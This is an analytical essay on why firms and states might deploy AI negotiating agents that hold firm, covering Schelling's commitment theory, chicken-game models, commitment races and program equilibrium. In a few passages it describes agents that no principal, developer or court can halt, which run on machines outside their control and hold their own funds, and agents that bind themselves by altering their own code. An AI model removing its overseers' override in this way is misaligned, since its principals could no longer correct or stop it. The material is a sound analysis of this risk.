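# Commercial and state incentives to deploy stubborn AI negotiating agents

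## What makes a negotiating agent stubborn

A negotiating agent is a person or computer program that bargains on behalf of a principal, which may be a firm, a person or a government. Companies have long sent buyers to do this, clients have sent lawyers and states have sent ambassadors. An AI agent, here a program built on a language model that can exchange offers and accept or refuse them, can take over the same role. Whoever sets one up has to decide how far it may give way. An agent that gives way easily will close many deals, some of them bad, while refusing to give way at all may bring better terms or no deal.

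Suppose a seller won't part with a machine for less than 200, and a buyer will pay up to 300 for it. These figures are their reservation prices, the worst price at which each still prefers a deal to no deal. The difference between them, 100, is the surplus, which is the total gain from a deal compared with no deal. The price determines how the two divide it. At 250 each gains 50; at 290 the seller gains 90 and the buyer 10. Any price between 200 and 300 would leave both better off, so if the buyer holds out for 220, the seller holds out for 280 and the talks collapse, the result is an impasse, a negotiation that ends without a deal although a mutually beneficial one existed. If the machine were worth only 150 to the buyer, ending without a sale would not be an impasse, because there would be no surplus to lose.

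### Schelling's argument

The example so far does not determine the price. Suppose that each side knows both reservation prices, and the buyer announces that 220 is her limit. The seller knows that she would pay 230, or even 280, rather than leave without the machine, so he has little reason to believe her. She has as little reason to believe any limit he announces. The economist Thomas Schelling treated this as the central puzzle of bargaining in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). At any price within the range, at least one party would accept a worse one if pressed, and the other party knows this.

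Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up the ability to retreat. In bargaining, he wrote, "weakness is often strength, freedom may be freedom to capitulate". In his example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he does. The same device works in the machine example. Suppose the buyer bets 100 that she will not pay more than 210. If she then pays 250, she gains 50 on the machine but loses 100 on the bet, which leaves her 50 worse off than no deal. Any price above 210 now leaves her worse off than no deal, so the bet has lowered her true reservation price from 300 to 210. The seller can now gain at most 10, and does best to accept it.

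A commitment, in this sense, is something a party does now that rules out conceding later or leaves it with too much to lose by conceding. Keeping a commitment can look foolish, as when a buyer who values a machine at 300 refuses to pay 250. In 1965, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn called the wider class of such tactics the "rationality of irrationality", meaning that a party can gain an advantage by acting irrationally, or because the other side expects it to.

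Schelling himself pointed out a weakness in the bet. If the sale goes through at 210, the person on the other side of the bet collects nothing. The seller can therefore offer that person a small sum to release the buyer, and once she is free, the whole range from 200 to 300 is open again. So the strength of a commitment depends on whether the other side can reach the person who could cancel it, and on whether that person would agree to do so.

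A delegate under fixed instructions is harder to push into concessions. Schelling imagined a buyer whose board has authorised him to pay no more than a fixed price and cannot lawfully meet again for several months. If the seller knows this, he gains nothing by pressing the buyer, and he cannot press the board. A messenger with a final offer has the same advantage if the deadline will pass before he could travel home for new orders. Schelling also observed that when Congress has fixed the government's position by law and plainly will not reconvene in time to change it, American negotiators have a position that their counterparts can see is firm.

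His other famous case is a driver. Two cars are on a collision course, and each driver would rather swerve than crash but would prefer that the other swerve first. One of them accelerates until he can no longer stop. If the other driver notices, she has to swerve, because only she can still prevent the crash. In a later version, the driver pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2014) put numbers on a contest of this type in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes on deterrence. The winner gains 1, a side that backs down alone loses 1, each side loses 5 in a collision, and neither gains or loses if neither escalates. Without commitments, in the equilibrium Slantchev considers the reasonable prediction, each side escalates one time in five and loses 0.2 on average. A party that first removes its own option of backing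 down, in full view of its opponent, gains 1, because the opponent must then choose between losing 1 and losing 5.

That result depends on the opponent still being free to yield. If the seller has already committed to 290 when the buyer commits to 210, no price satisfies both and the surplus of 100 is lost. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by letter, with each letter binding once signed. Either may sign before the other's letter arrives, and then there is no sale. The danger grows in a commitment race, in which each party hurries to bind itself before the other does.

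This argument concerns what bargainers have reason to do. Schelling illustrated it with cases from wage disputes and diplomacy but did not test it, and he conceded that an observer can seldom tell a deliberate use of the tactic from an accidental one. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a recollection from 1993, he said that he had the idea in graduate school and then kept seeing it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. The original essay became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In a footnote to it, he observed that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves, and that most of the methods they try are ambiguous, unsure or only occasionally available.

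### From a tough prompt to a system nobody can stop

AI agents may offer new ways to hold firm in a negotiation, and these vary widely in strength. The clearest way to rank them is by who still has an override, meaning the power to stop the agent or change its position. A principal, developer, platform or court could hold this power.

The buyer of the machine might start with a prompt that tells her agent, in ordinary language, to open at 205, concede slowly and try to stay below 210. This makes the agent tough, but it can still accept 260 if the seller argues well, and she can rewrite the prompt whenever she likes. The company that developed the model and the platform that runs it also have a full override. A seller who knows that she would pay 300 therefore has as much reason to wait as before.

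A buyer can set a firmer price limit by putting a check outside the language model, so that the software rejects any deal above 210 whatever the model has said. The seller then can't get a higher price by arguing with the agent. But the buyer can raise the limit in a minute, and a seller who knows this will stop arguing with the agent and wait for her. For bargaining purposes her agent is still flexible, meaning that it accepts any offer better than no deal, or that its principal can make it do so.

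An agent becomes committed, meaning that it will not abandon its position during the negotiation, when it and its principal cannot contact each other. The buyer sends it off with a limit of 210 and a deadline of Friday, and leaves no channel between them before then. This is the software counterpart of Schelling's board that cannot meet. The buyer has given up her own override until Friday, but the company that hosts the agent can still suspend it, the developer can withdraw the model, and a court can order either of them to act. Unlike Schelling's directors, who could not act between meetings, the buyer can also bypass the agent by telephoning the seller on Thursday and offering 250 herself.

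An irrevocable commitment closes that gap, because neither the agent nor its principal can undo it before it takes effect. Schelling mentioned the time lock on a bank vault, and trucks with signs stating that the driver does not control the alarm and lock. A robber gains nothing by threatening someone who can't open the door. The buyer's equivalent would be a self-executing program that holds a deposit of 100 and destroys it if she pays more than 210 for the machine by any route. This works like the bet, but without a third party whom the seller could pay to release her. Such a program is hard to build because it has to detect a private sale at 250, and if it can't, she keeps her deposit. If it works, only outsiders can override it, such as a court with power over the parties or whoever operates the computers that run the program. Otherwise, the buyer is bound until the lock expires.

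The extreme case, as Slantchev describes it, is a mechanism that retaliates automatically and that its owner cannot halt once it is triggered. His main example is the fictional doomsday device in *Dr. Strangelove*, which fails to deter anyone because its builders have not told the other side about it. He also cites Nikita Khrushchev's claim, which was only a claim, that Soviet rockets would fly automatically in a fight over Berlin. The real arrangements he describes could be called off or reversed. In a Cold War crisis, American bombers were to fly to holding points outside Soviet territory and turn back unless they received an explicit order to attack, so that a failure of communications would end in retreat. Many countries have procedures that automatically impose tariffs in response to foreign export subsidies, but a legislature can repeal a tariff law. No principal, developer, platform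 or court could halt an AI agent at this extreme, perhaps because it ran on machines outside their control and held its own funds.

How firmly an agent holds a position is separate from how much it demands. If the buyer locked her limit at 250 instead of 210, she would be setting a fair floor, meaning that she would refuse less than an equal share but not demand more. If the seller also set a fair floor, and both agreed on the size of the surplus, they could trade at 250. But a buyer locked at 210 and a seller locked at 290 can only reach an impasse.

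### Software as a delegate

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (Anthony DiGiovanni, June 2026) starts from the premise that advanced AI systems might be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot. One reason is that a program does not tire during a long session. Another is that a human delegate often has a private motive to settle because, as Schelling noted, an employee's reward may depend more on whether there is an agreement than on how good its terms are. A program earns no commission, though its training could still give it a similar bias towards closing.

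Copying an agent across many negotiations may matter more. Schelling argued that a union which bargains with many plants can hold firm more convincingly than a management with only one, because a concession at one plant would weaken the union's position at the others. A firm that runs the same agent in a thousand negotiations can likewise argue that if the agent gives way in one, every other counterpart will expect the same.

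The boldest claim for software agents is that the other side might be able to read their code to check whether they will hold firm, which nobody can do with a human negotiator. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, an analysis of how future AI systems might bind themselves, notes that early work on AI safety often pictured agents examining each other's source code, or letting a trusted third party do so. If an agent's code plainly contained no way of paying 211, its refusal would be credible without a bet or a board of directors.

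The same analysis gives reasons to doubt that AI systems will be credible. Developers build today's systems mostly by training them in large, complex environments, which may leave the systems as opaque as human brains. People share an evolutionary history and have long practice at judging one another, so independently trained AI systems could be worse than humans at making themselves believed. Even inspectors who could read an agent perfectly might miss arrangements it had made elsewhere beforehand.

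A simpler objection is that an owner who still controls the agent can edit it, switch it off, or start a second copy with a limit of 280. Easy copying makes the agent's firmness look like a general policy, but it also makes any single copy disposable. The other side cannot rule out an override by reading the agent's code, because the owner's power to override usually lies outside the code, in her account password or her contract with the platform. To verify that a commitment is real, the other side therefore has to check the owner as well as the agent. Slantchev's warning about delegation applies here too: a real constraint that the opponent does not believe can produce the deadlock it was supposed to prevent.

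An owner might accept these difficulties because she fears being exploited. A flexible agent acting for the buyer will take any price below 300. A seller who finds this out can ask for 299, refuse to move, and leave her with 1 out of a surplus of 100. She might bind her agent so that she can do the same to him, or only to stop him from doing it to her. Either way, each step that makes her agent harder to pressure also makes it harder for her to correct if she has misjudged the seller or set the wrong limit. DiGiovanni's model leaves out the strategic choices of the humans who develop AI systems, so it remains an open question whether the fear of exploitation gives firms and governments enough reason to give up their override and, if it does, how many of these steps they will take.

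## When fear of exploitation makes commitment worthwhile

A buyer who fears that a seller will demand 299 should bind her agent only if that leaves her better off than staying flexible. That depends on how the seller has set up his agent, and his best choice depends on hers. Game theory is a way to work out both choices together.

### The choice between two agents

In the simplest version, each principal picks either a flexible agent or a committed one without seeing the other's choice. A committed agent insists on 80 of the surplus of 100, so it holds out for a price of 220 if it works for the buyer and 280 if it works for the seller. Two flexible agents settle at 250, which gives each principal 50. A committed agent that meets a flexible one takes 80, and the flexible agent accepts the remaining 20 because it is better than nothing. Two committed agents reach an impasse. In the table, the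 buyer's gain comes first.

| | Seller's agent flexible | Seller's agent committed |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer's agent flexible** | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| **Buyer's agent committed** | 80, 20 | 0, 0 |

If the seller's agent is flexible, the buyer does better to commit, because she gets 80 instead of 50. If the seller's agent is committed, she does better to stay flexible and take 20 instead of nothing. The contest between the two drivers has the same structure, which game theorists call chicken.

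This game is chicken, in which the best reply to a stubborn opponent is to give way, and that limits how many principals will choose stubbornness. It is easily mistaken for a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by being aggressive whatever the other does. Every principal would then field a committed agent and every negotiation would fail, leaving both sides worse off. The game is chicken only if the principals prefer 20 to an impasse. If they were fierce rivals, and each would rather have no deal than let the other take 80, it would be a prisoner's dilemma.

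Now suppose that many firms trade machines with one another, meet at random, and use the same agent for buying and selling. Let q be the share of agents that are committed, and d the fraction of the surplus that they demand, here 0.8. A committed agent earns d when it meets a flexible one, which happens with probability 1 − q, and otherwise earns nothing. Its average is therefore (1 − q)d. A flexible agent earns 1 − d against a committed agent and one half against another flexible agent, for an average of q(1 − d) + (1 − q)/2. The two averages are equal when

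q = 2d − 1.

At d = 0.8 this share is 60%, and it is stable. If only 30% of agents were committed, a committed agent would average 56 and a flexible one 41, so more firms would commit. At 80% the averages would be 16 and 26, so some firms would switch back to flexible agents. At 60% both kinds average 32, compared with 50 if every firm stayed flexible. The difference is lost in the 36% of meetings (0.6 × 0.6) in which two committed agents face each other.

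| Demand, out of 100 | Stable share of committed agents | Meetings that end in impasse | Average gain per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 80 | 60% | 36% | 32 |
| 90 | 80% | 64% | 18 |
| 99 | 98% | 96% | 2 |

Firms in this game can gain by demanding more than 80. When 60% of agents demand 80 and the rest are flexible, a firm that demands 90 averages 36 instead of 32, because flexible agents accept anything better than no deal. Other firms then have a reason to copy it, and the market moves toward the lower rows of the table.

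The stable mixture also depends on firms both buying and selling. If buyers and sellers are separate groups, one side can end up fully committed and the other fully flexible. Suppose that 65% of sellers have committed agents but only 55% of buyers do. Sellers then do better by committing, because they meet fewer committed opponents than buyers do, and buyers do better with flexible agents. More sellers commit and more buyers stop doing so, until every seller takes 80 and every buyer 20. There are no impasses, but buyers get 30 less on every machine than they would from an even split, and no buyer can improve her position by committing alone.

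### Why fear alone favours flexibility

In a one-off negotiation, the buyer can apply the same formula to her own estimate of the probability that the seller's agent is committed. If both sides would demand 80, committing gives her a better average result when that probability is below 60%. At 10%, she averages 72 by committing and 47 by staying flexible. At 90%, the figures are 8 and 23. So when neither side can see the other's choice, expecting a committed counterpart is a reason not to commit.

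Fear of a larger demand makes committing more attractive, even though greater certainty that the demand is coming makes it less so. Suppose that the buyer would still insist on 80 but suspects that the seller's agent is locked at 299. If she is right, she gains only 1 by staying flexible, so committing is worthwhile unless she is more than about 97% sure. Her expected gain from committing still comes entirely from the chance that his agent is flexible, because committing against a locked agent loses her that 1.

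Fear does feed conflict in some other games. In a stag hunt, each side prefers peace if the other is peaceful and aggression if the other is aggressive, so mutual fear escalates into conflict. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2009) contrasts this with chicken, which it describes as a model of preemption and deterrence. *Unique Equilibria in Conflict Games with Incomplete Information*, a draft on games of this kind, calls a player "opportunistic" if they are aggressive towards a peaceful opponent and back down from an aggressive one. The buyer of the machine is opportunistic in this sense.

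A real dispute can resemble either of the two games, depending on how much the sides would lose in a conflict. In a draft of *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2016) study a bargaining game in which either side can issue a challenge, committing itself to start a conflict unless the other concedes. In the published version, Baliga and Sjöström (2020) find that one side's readiness to challenge makes the other more likely to challenge only if conflict would do them little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise it makes the other side less likely to challenge, as in the machine game.

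They also find that the probability of conflict can rise or fall as the losses from conflict grow. In the machine game, it only falls. If each side lost an extra 20 in an impasse, the stable share of committed agents would drop from 60% to about 43%. But that calculation holds the demand at 80. A party with more to lose from an impasse will also concede more, which makes challenging it more profitable.

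Fear can justify commitment through preemption. A buyer who expects the seller to lock his agent tomorrow has a reason to lock hers today, if she has a good enough chance of being first. Suppose both try to commit. In some fraction of cases, one side commits early enough for the other to see it and give way, and each side is equally likely to be the early one. The other cases end in impasse. The buyer then averages 50 times that fraction, which beats the 20 she would get by staying flexible once the fraction exceeds 40%. Above that point, trying to commit is better whatever the other side does, so both try. The chance of being first has turned chicken into a prisoner's dilemma. At 50%, for example, half of all meetings fail and each side averages 25, although two flexible agents would have got 50 each.

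Fear can also justify commitment when refusing one demand softens later ones. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI (2025)*, a survey of what can go wrong when AI agents interact, gives the example of a seller who refuses a low but still positive offer to get better offers later. The same reasoning applies to a buyer who is offered 20 out of a total of 100. Refusing costs her 20, but she gains 30 if a later seller asks for an even split instead of demanding 80. Refusing therefore pays if it has better than a two-in-three chance of softening one later demand. A firm that runs the same agent in a thousand negotiations may easily meet this condition, as long as its counterparts hear about the refusals. A family selling its only house can't benefit this way because it has no later deals to protect.

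Both greedy and frightened principals can use preemption and deterrence. Asking what the buyer would do if she knew the seller's agent was flexible helps tell the motives apart. If she would still lock her agent at 220, she wants the extra 30, since she has nothing to defend against. A purely defensive buyer would be content with 250 and want protection only from higher prices.

In *Taboo "equilibrium"*, the follow-up to his bargaining model, DiGiovanni warns against using fear as an explanation. He considers the idea that an agent "doesn't want to be exploited" a rule of thumb that explains little by itself. An explanation has to specify what the agent would do, how it expects its counterpart to respond, and why that would leave it better off. The buyer who locks her agent at 220 because she is sure the seller has already locked his at 280 fails this test because locking gains her nothing,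 even though her fear is genuine.

### Refusing less than half

A fair floor at 250 fits the defensive motive better. Against a flexible seller, it earns the buyer 50, the same as a flexible agent would. Against a seller whose agent is locked at 280, it earns her nothing, while a flexible agent would earn her 20. The floor can make up for this loss only if some sellers who would have demanded 280 ask for 250 once they learn about the floor.

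Let a be the share of would-be aggressors who adjust in this way. In meetings with would-be aggressors, the floor earns 50a on average and a flexible agent earns 20, so the floor is better if a is above 40%. For a demand d, the condition is

a > 2(1 − d).

Whether a floor pays does not depend on the number of would-be aggressors, because the two kinds of agent earn the same against everyone else. It depends heavily on the size of the demand. If aggressive sellers ask for 260, a floor pays only if more than 80% of them adjust. If they ask for 299, more than 2% is enough. A fair floor is therefore a good response to extreme demands but a poor one to mild demands. Sellers also have to learn of the floor early, because a seller who has already locked his agent can no longer adjust.

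Economic theory gives the fair floor some support. *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen, 1997) models a population in which successful ways of bargaining spread and agents may recognise each other's strategies. "Obstinate" agents make the same demand of everyone, while "sophisticated" agents adapt to what they expect their opponent to do. When everyone knows the size of the surplus, evolution favours obstinate agents that insist on at least half, and every bargain ends in an equal split.

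Such a population can keep greedy agents out. Suppose every agent in the market either holds a fair floor or is flexible, so that all of them average 50. A newcomer that demands 80 gets 80 from flexible agents and nothing from those with a floor, so it averages more than 50 only if more than 62.5% of the market is flexible. Even a newcomer that demands almost everything needs more than half the market to be flexible.

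Getting to that position is harder. In the market where 60% of agents demand 80 and 40% are flexible, a firm that is the only one to adopt a fair floor averages 20 if no aggressor adjusts to it, while the others average 32. If agents raise their demands until they ask for everything, nobody earns anything. Even a few firms that settle for half will then gain when they meet each other.

Fair floors also invite free-riding. A flexible agent earns 50 in a market where the other agents have fair floors, because those floors already make greedy demands unprofitable. If setting up a floor takes any money or effort, an owner has a reason to rely on other owners' floors instead, and if enough owners do so, the greedy demands return. Uncertainty about the size of the surplus weakens the result further. In an earlier working-paper version, Ellingsen found that flexible behaviour then tends to reappear,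 which attracts greedy demands and brings back some risk of conflict.

### The commitment races problem

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described commitment races as a general danger in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), which he introduced as "strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held". The essay concerns agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences and ignore how a situation arose. If a seller has committed to a price of 280 purely to exploit the buyer, such an agent pays it anyway, because refusing now would gain it nothing. It will also threaten anyone who seems likely to give in. When two such agents are about to meet, each has an incentive to commit first.

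An agent is ahead in Kokotajlo's race if it has bound itself by the time its counterpart learns about it and still has a choice to make. Committing earlier is not always enough. Suppose the seller binds his agent at noon and the buyer binds hers at three, without having learned what he did. His earlier commitment cannot have influenced her.

The race gives agents a reason to commit before they have thought carefully. All of them would gain if everyone first learned more about the world and each other, but each gains by committing a little sooner. Kokotajlo uses this to answer the objection that intelligent systems would never make such foolish commitments, arguing that a system may commit before it is wise enough to see the mistake.

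Two agents can fail to agree even if both want only to resist bullying. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems commit to punishing unfair demands but define fairness differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. Both standards lead to a price of 250 for the machine, but they can give different results in other cases. If a large firm and a small firm divide 100 hours of computing time, of which the small firm can use at most 60, the Nash standard gives each firm 50 hours. The Kalai–Smorodinsky standard gives the small firm 37.5 hours and the large firm 62.5. If the small firm's agent refuses anything below 50 and the large firm's agent refuses anything below 62.5, they cannot agree, because together they require 112.5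 hours.

Kokotajlo expected advanced AI to be more prone to such races than people are, because it might bind itself by altering its own code, be believed more easily, and have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. He meant future systems that can modify themselves, which are very different from a purchasing agent that its owner can restart. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* says that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which increases the incentive to delegate them to AI agents. The survey adds that agents able to commit were not yet widespread.

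One reply is that a sensible agent would not reward whoever commits first. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a rule for this, which *Probabilistic Negotiation* works through for a sum of 10. If the proposer asks for 6 and offers 4, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below five in six. On average, the proposer then gets slightly less than the 5 they would get from an even split. The responder still usually accepts because the unequal offer might be an honest mistake.

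In the machine example, the rule means that the buyer accepts a price of 280 with a probability just under 62.5%. A seller who insists on that price then averages just under 50, and she averages about 12.5. Against the same seller, she would have got 20 with a flexible agent and nothing with a fair floor. By the same calculation as before, the rule does better than flexibility once more than 20% of would-be aggressors adjust, which is half the share that outright refusal needs. But a seller now loses almost nothing by insisting on 280, so he has less reason to adjust. Her agent must also actually walk away from a gain of 20 about three times in eight. The rule is therefore a commitment too, and it deters a seller only if he learns of it in time and believes it.

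*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve (2025)*, an online essay whose title refers to artificial superintelligence, argues instead that agents don't have to hurry. An agent can think as long as it likes, provided it commits before it examines the other side's commitment. Two careful agents would then each demand close to half.

The essay also proposes a way to limit the damage if the demands overlap slightly. If both sides insist on 51% of a pie, each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%. Losses grow quickly as the demands rise. Two demands of 60% would leave each side with 20%, and two of 67% would leave nothing.

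Four days after publishing it, the author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could gain by adding an exception and yielding to any party that bound itself without being able to know of the exception. Yielding cannot have encouraged that party to bind itself. But if agents add this exception, parties can again win by binding themselves without knowing of it. The author still thought the penalty rule could stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

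### Commitments that depend on the other side's

The committed agents considered so far insist on the same number whoever they meet. DiGiovanni's 2026 model also allows commitments that depend on the other side. Two AI agents, Alice and Bob, each choose a program that determines what they demand and what they do if bargaining fails. Each program can use information about the other. In one of his examples, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually accept this, and otherwise refuses anything less than half.

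The model has two phases. In the first, the agents can prepare by thinking for longer or developing new ways to commit. They can also bind themselves in part, for example by handing their remaining decisions to a successor trained to follow certain principles, and leave the final choice of program until later. The second phase begins when each agent knows which program the other has committed to. The programs then bargain, and they either agree on a division or lock in incompatible demands.

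Alice and Bob can also open or close the channels through which they would learn of each other's commitments. A driver wearing a blindfold cannot be intimidated by seeing the other driver throw away his steering wheel. Similarly, Alice might close her channel to show Bob that a high demand would not influence her. The risk is that Bob does the same, and then neither can see that their commitments conflict.

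DiGiovanni explains why agents whose commitments can respond to each other could still reach an impasse, even if they can make themselves fully believed and have no private information. Suppose that the seller has registered his program on a server that both sides trust, and that the buyer can read it before choosing her own. Reading it lets her avoid an incompatible demand. But the seller can anticipate that a buyer who reads it probably means to adapt, so he has a reason to make his program ask for 280 if she has read it and 250 if she has not. Reading it would then guarantee her 20. If she instead locks her limit at 250 without reading it, she gets 50 if his program asks for 250 and nothing if it asks for more. On average, she does better by not reading it if she thinks the chance that it asks for 250 is above 40%.

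She could instead build the caution into her program, which would start with a firm demand and lower it only if the two programs were about to clash. But the seller can anticipate this as well and have his program demand more from any program that backs down this way. If she expects that, she may prefer a program that does not back down, despite the risk of impasse. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that the ability to read programs might make aggressive commitments more credible, and so more attractive, but might also help agents avoid a breakdown.

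Another hope is that advanced agents will reason so similarly that each can predict the other's choice from its own, as identical copies could. An agent that chose a fair demand could then expect a fair demand in return. DiGiovanni doubts that they would be similar enough, because two agents might accept the same theory of rational choice and still describe the problem differently or give weight to different evidence about each other.

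These arguments lead DiGiovanni to drop game theorists' usual assumption that the parties will reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each party's strategy is the best reply to what the others actually do. The 60% share of committed agents is a prediction of this kind, and it is most plausible where firms make many similar deals, see how each kind of agent performs, and switch to the better one. DiGiovanni is concerned with bargains in which an agent may not want to learn the other's strategy before locking in its own, because that knowledge could leave it with a worse deal.

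One objection is that rational agents could learn enough from each other's past behaviour. He replies that past behaviour is a poor guide, because earlier dealings may have involved lower stakes or stronger legal protection, and the other agent may have changed its expectations since. He would instead study which beliefs agents could plausibly hold about each other, and what each would do given those beliefs. He does not conclude that impasse is inevitable, and he considers safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave neither side worse off, among the most promising remedies.

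His model covers only two agents at a time and leaves out reputation, so it does not apply to a firm that refuses one bad deal to protect the next thousand. But dropping the assumption of equilibrium changes the machine game's predictions for a single negotiation. If the buyer and seller each put the chance of meeting a committed agent at 30%, both will commit and the sale will certainly fail. If each puts it at 90%, both will send flexible agents and trade at 250. The principals misjudge each other in both cases, but greater fear of meeting a committed agent leads them to a deal.

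## Why a commitment must be seen and believed

A buyer who locks her agent at a maximum price of 220 benefits only if the lock leads the seller to ask for less, and his price depends on what he believes about her agent. If he doesn't know about the lock and asks for 250, her agent refuses and the sale fails, whereas a flexible agent would have accepted and gained her 50. If he knows about the lock but expects her to remove it, he asks for 250 and waits.

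### Instructions that the other side cannot see

Economists call it strategic delegation when a principal chooses an agent, or the terms of the agent's contract, to change how other people bargain. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether this still works when the other side cannot observe the contract.

His answer is no under certain conditions, and the machine example shows why. The buyer does best if her agent accepts any price below 300. Her secret instructions cannot change the price the seller asks, so she has no reason to tell the agent anything else. The seller can work this out, so he treats the agent as flexible even if she has locked it.

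The conditions are that both sides know of a contract that solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent, such as getting it to work hard, and that principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz thought these conditions would typically fail. When they do, a clause that a firm adopts for some other reason can also commit its agent. Suppose every firm in an industry pays its purchasing staff a bonus for staying under budget, because otherwise they overspend. A seller who knows this can expect a hard bargain without seeing anyone's contract. AI purchasing agents might become credible in the same way if every firm gave them a strict spending cap to prevent fraud, though Katz did not consider this case.

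In practice, hidden delegation can leave a principal worse off than bargaining in person. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) tested this in *Strategic Delegation* with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a division of a sum and both players get nothing if the responder refuses. In some versions the proposer could use a delegate, and in others the responder could. When responders used delegates and proposers could not observe the arrangement, the responders' share fell, because proposers expected the delegates to accept tough offers more readily. This loss contrasts with Katz's basic case, in which a hidden contract leaves the principal no better or worse off. The delegates were people, so the experiment does not show whether a seller would also expect an unfamiliar AI agent to accept tough offers more readily.

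Proposers who used a delegate got a larger share, whether they had to delegate or chose to. Commitment cannot explain this, because a proposer's offer is final with or without a delegate. Sutan and Vranceanu, in *Lying about Delegation*, suggest that responders could no longer blame the proposer for an unfair offer, or did not want to punish the delegate.

Their own experiment, run in Dijon in late 2014 with 255 participants, let proposers pretend that a delegate had made the decision. A proposer had 200 units to divide, and the offer to the responder was either 80 or 30. A proposer who made the decision himself could offer 30, claim that a delegate had chosen it, and pay the delegate 10 to take the blame. If the responder accepted, the proposer kept 160. The responder saw the offer and the claim but could not check who had decided.

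In theory, a claim that anyone can make and nobody can check gives the listener no information when the two sides' interests are completely opposed. But if some proposers never lie, the claim carries some information, and a liar can profit from it. Sutan and Vranceanu found that a significant number of proposers did lie, although 20% of delegates refused to help them. Responders accepted low offers more readily when the rules allowed this kind of lie. So a buyer who says her agent is locked may benefit from the claim even if nobody can check it. However, the experiment measured the effect of shifting blame. The claim should also become less persuasive as more buyers make it falsely.

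### Reports that are sometimes wrong

Most ways of checking a commitment are more reliable than a bare claim but less reliable than perfect observation. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that even a slight chance of error in observing the first move removes the advantage of moving first.

Suppose a service offers to lock a buyer's agent at 220 for a fee of 5, and tells the seller whether the agent is locked. The seller then asks for either 220 or 280. An unlocked agent accepts either price, but a locked one accepts only 220. If the service's report is never wrong, the buyer pays the fee, the seller asks for 220, and the buyer gains 75.

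Now suppose the report is wrong one time in a hundred. If the seller is certain that she has paid for the lock, he will dismiss any report to the contrary as an error and still ask for 220. She can then save the fee and gain 80, so he cannot be certain that she has paid. If he is certain that she has not paid, he will dismiss a report of a lock as an error and ask for 280, which leaves her no reason to pay. The only stable outcome in which neither side chooses at random is therefore that she does not pay and he asks for 280. She gains 20, the same as if the service did not exist.

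*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, a 1997 reply by van Damme and Hurkens, points out that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding random choices. If the players may randomise, another equilibrium exists close to the result under perfect observation. In the example, the buyer pays for the lock about 99.7% of the time. The seller asks for 220 whenever the report shows a lock, and about 91% of the time when it shows none, because three out of four such reports are then errors. The buyer averages just under 75.

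In theory, then, the advantage could either survive or disappear. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested which happens when people play a game with the same structure. In each of their three main conditions, 20 leaders moved first and 20 followers replied. If the leader committed to the aggressive move and the follower gave way, the leader earned 4.80 and the follower 2.40. If the follower resisted, the leader earned 1.60 and the follower 0.80. If the leader chose the moderate move, the leader could expect 3.20 and the follower 4.80. Everyone played five rounds, each against a new opponent, and the followers knew how often their signal would be wrong.

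| Chance of a wrong signal | Leaders who committed in round 1 | Leaders who committed in round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

When signals had a 1% error rate, almost all leaders came to commit, and in the last round 18 of the 19 followers who faced a commitment gave way. At a 10% error rate, most leaders began cautiously, as Bagwell's theory suggests, but committed more often as they gained experience. The slight decline in commitment under perfect signals may have come from boredom, because some leaders switched to the moderate move for no obvious reason. The published version of the study reports no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

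So a report on an AI agent might not need to be perfect to be useful. But a firm that encounters a new verification service is more like a player in round one, when obvious noise discouraged commitment. The errors in the laboratory were also random, because players drew numbered chips from an urn, whereas a buyer who controls her own agent could deliberately produce a false report.

### Letting the other side read the program

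In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz formalized the idea of agents reading each other's code and called it program equilibrium. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) uses his solution to the prisoner's dilemma as an extreme example of what readable programs could achieve.

In one prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other nothing. Normally both defect. In Tennenholtz's version, each player submits a program that can read the other program's source code before it acts. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Both programs then cooperate, and each player earns 3. A player who submits any other program faces defection and earns at most 1. Neither has a reason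 to change, although they play only once and no court enforces an agreement.

The same device works for the sale of the machine. Buyer and seller could each submit a program that trades at 250 with an exact copy of itself and refuses to trade with any other program. Either of them would lose a gain of 50 by submitting something else. But a program that trades with its copies at 290 is just as stable, because a buyer who replaced it would lose her gain of 10. Any price between 200 and 300 can be an equilibrium, so readable code can make a position believable but doesn't determine whose position wins.

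Requiring an exact copy also makes the arrangement fragile, because two firms that write their programs separately will almost never produce identical text, even if the programs behave identically. DiGiovanni and Clifton build on a remedy that Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019. His programs usually simulate each other and respond to what the other would do, but occasionally cooperate without simulating, so that the chain of simulations ends.

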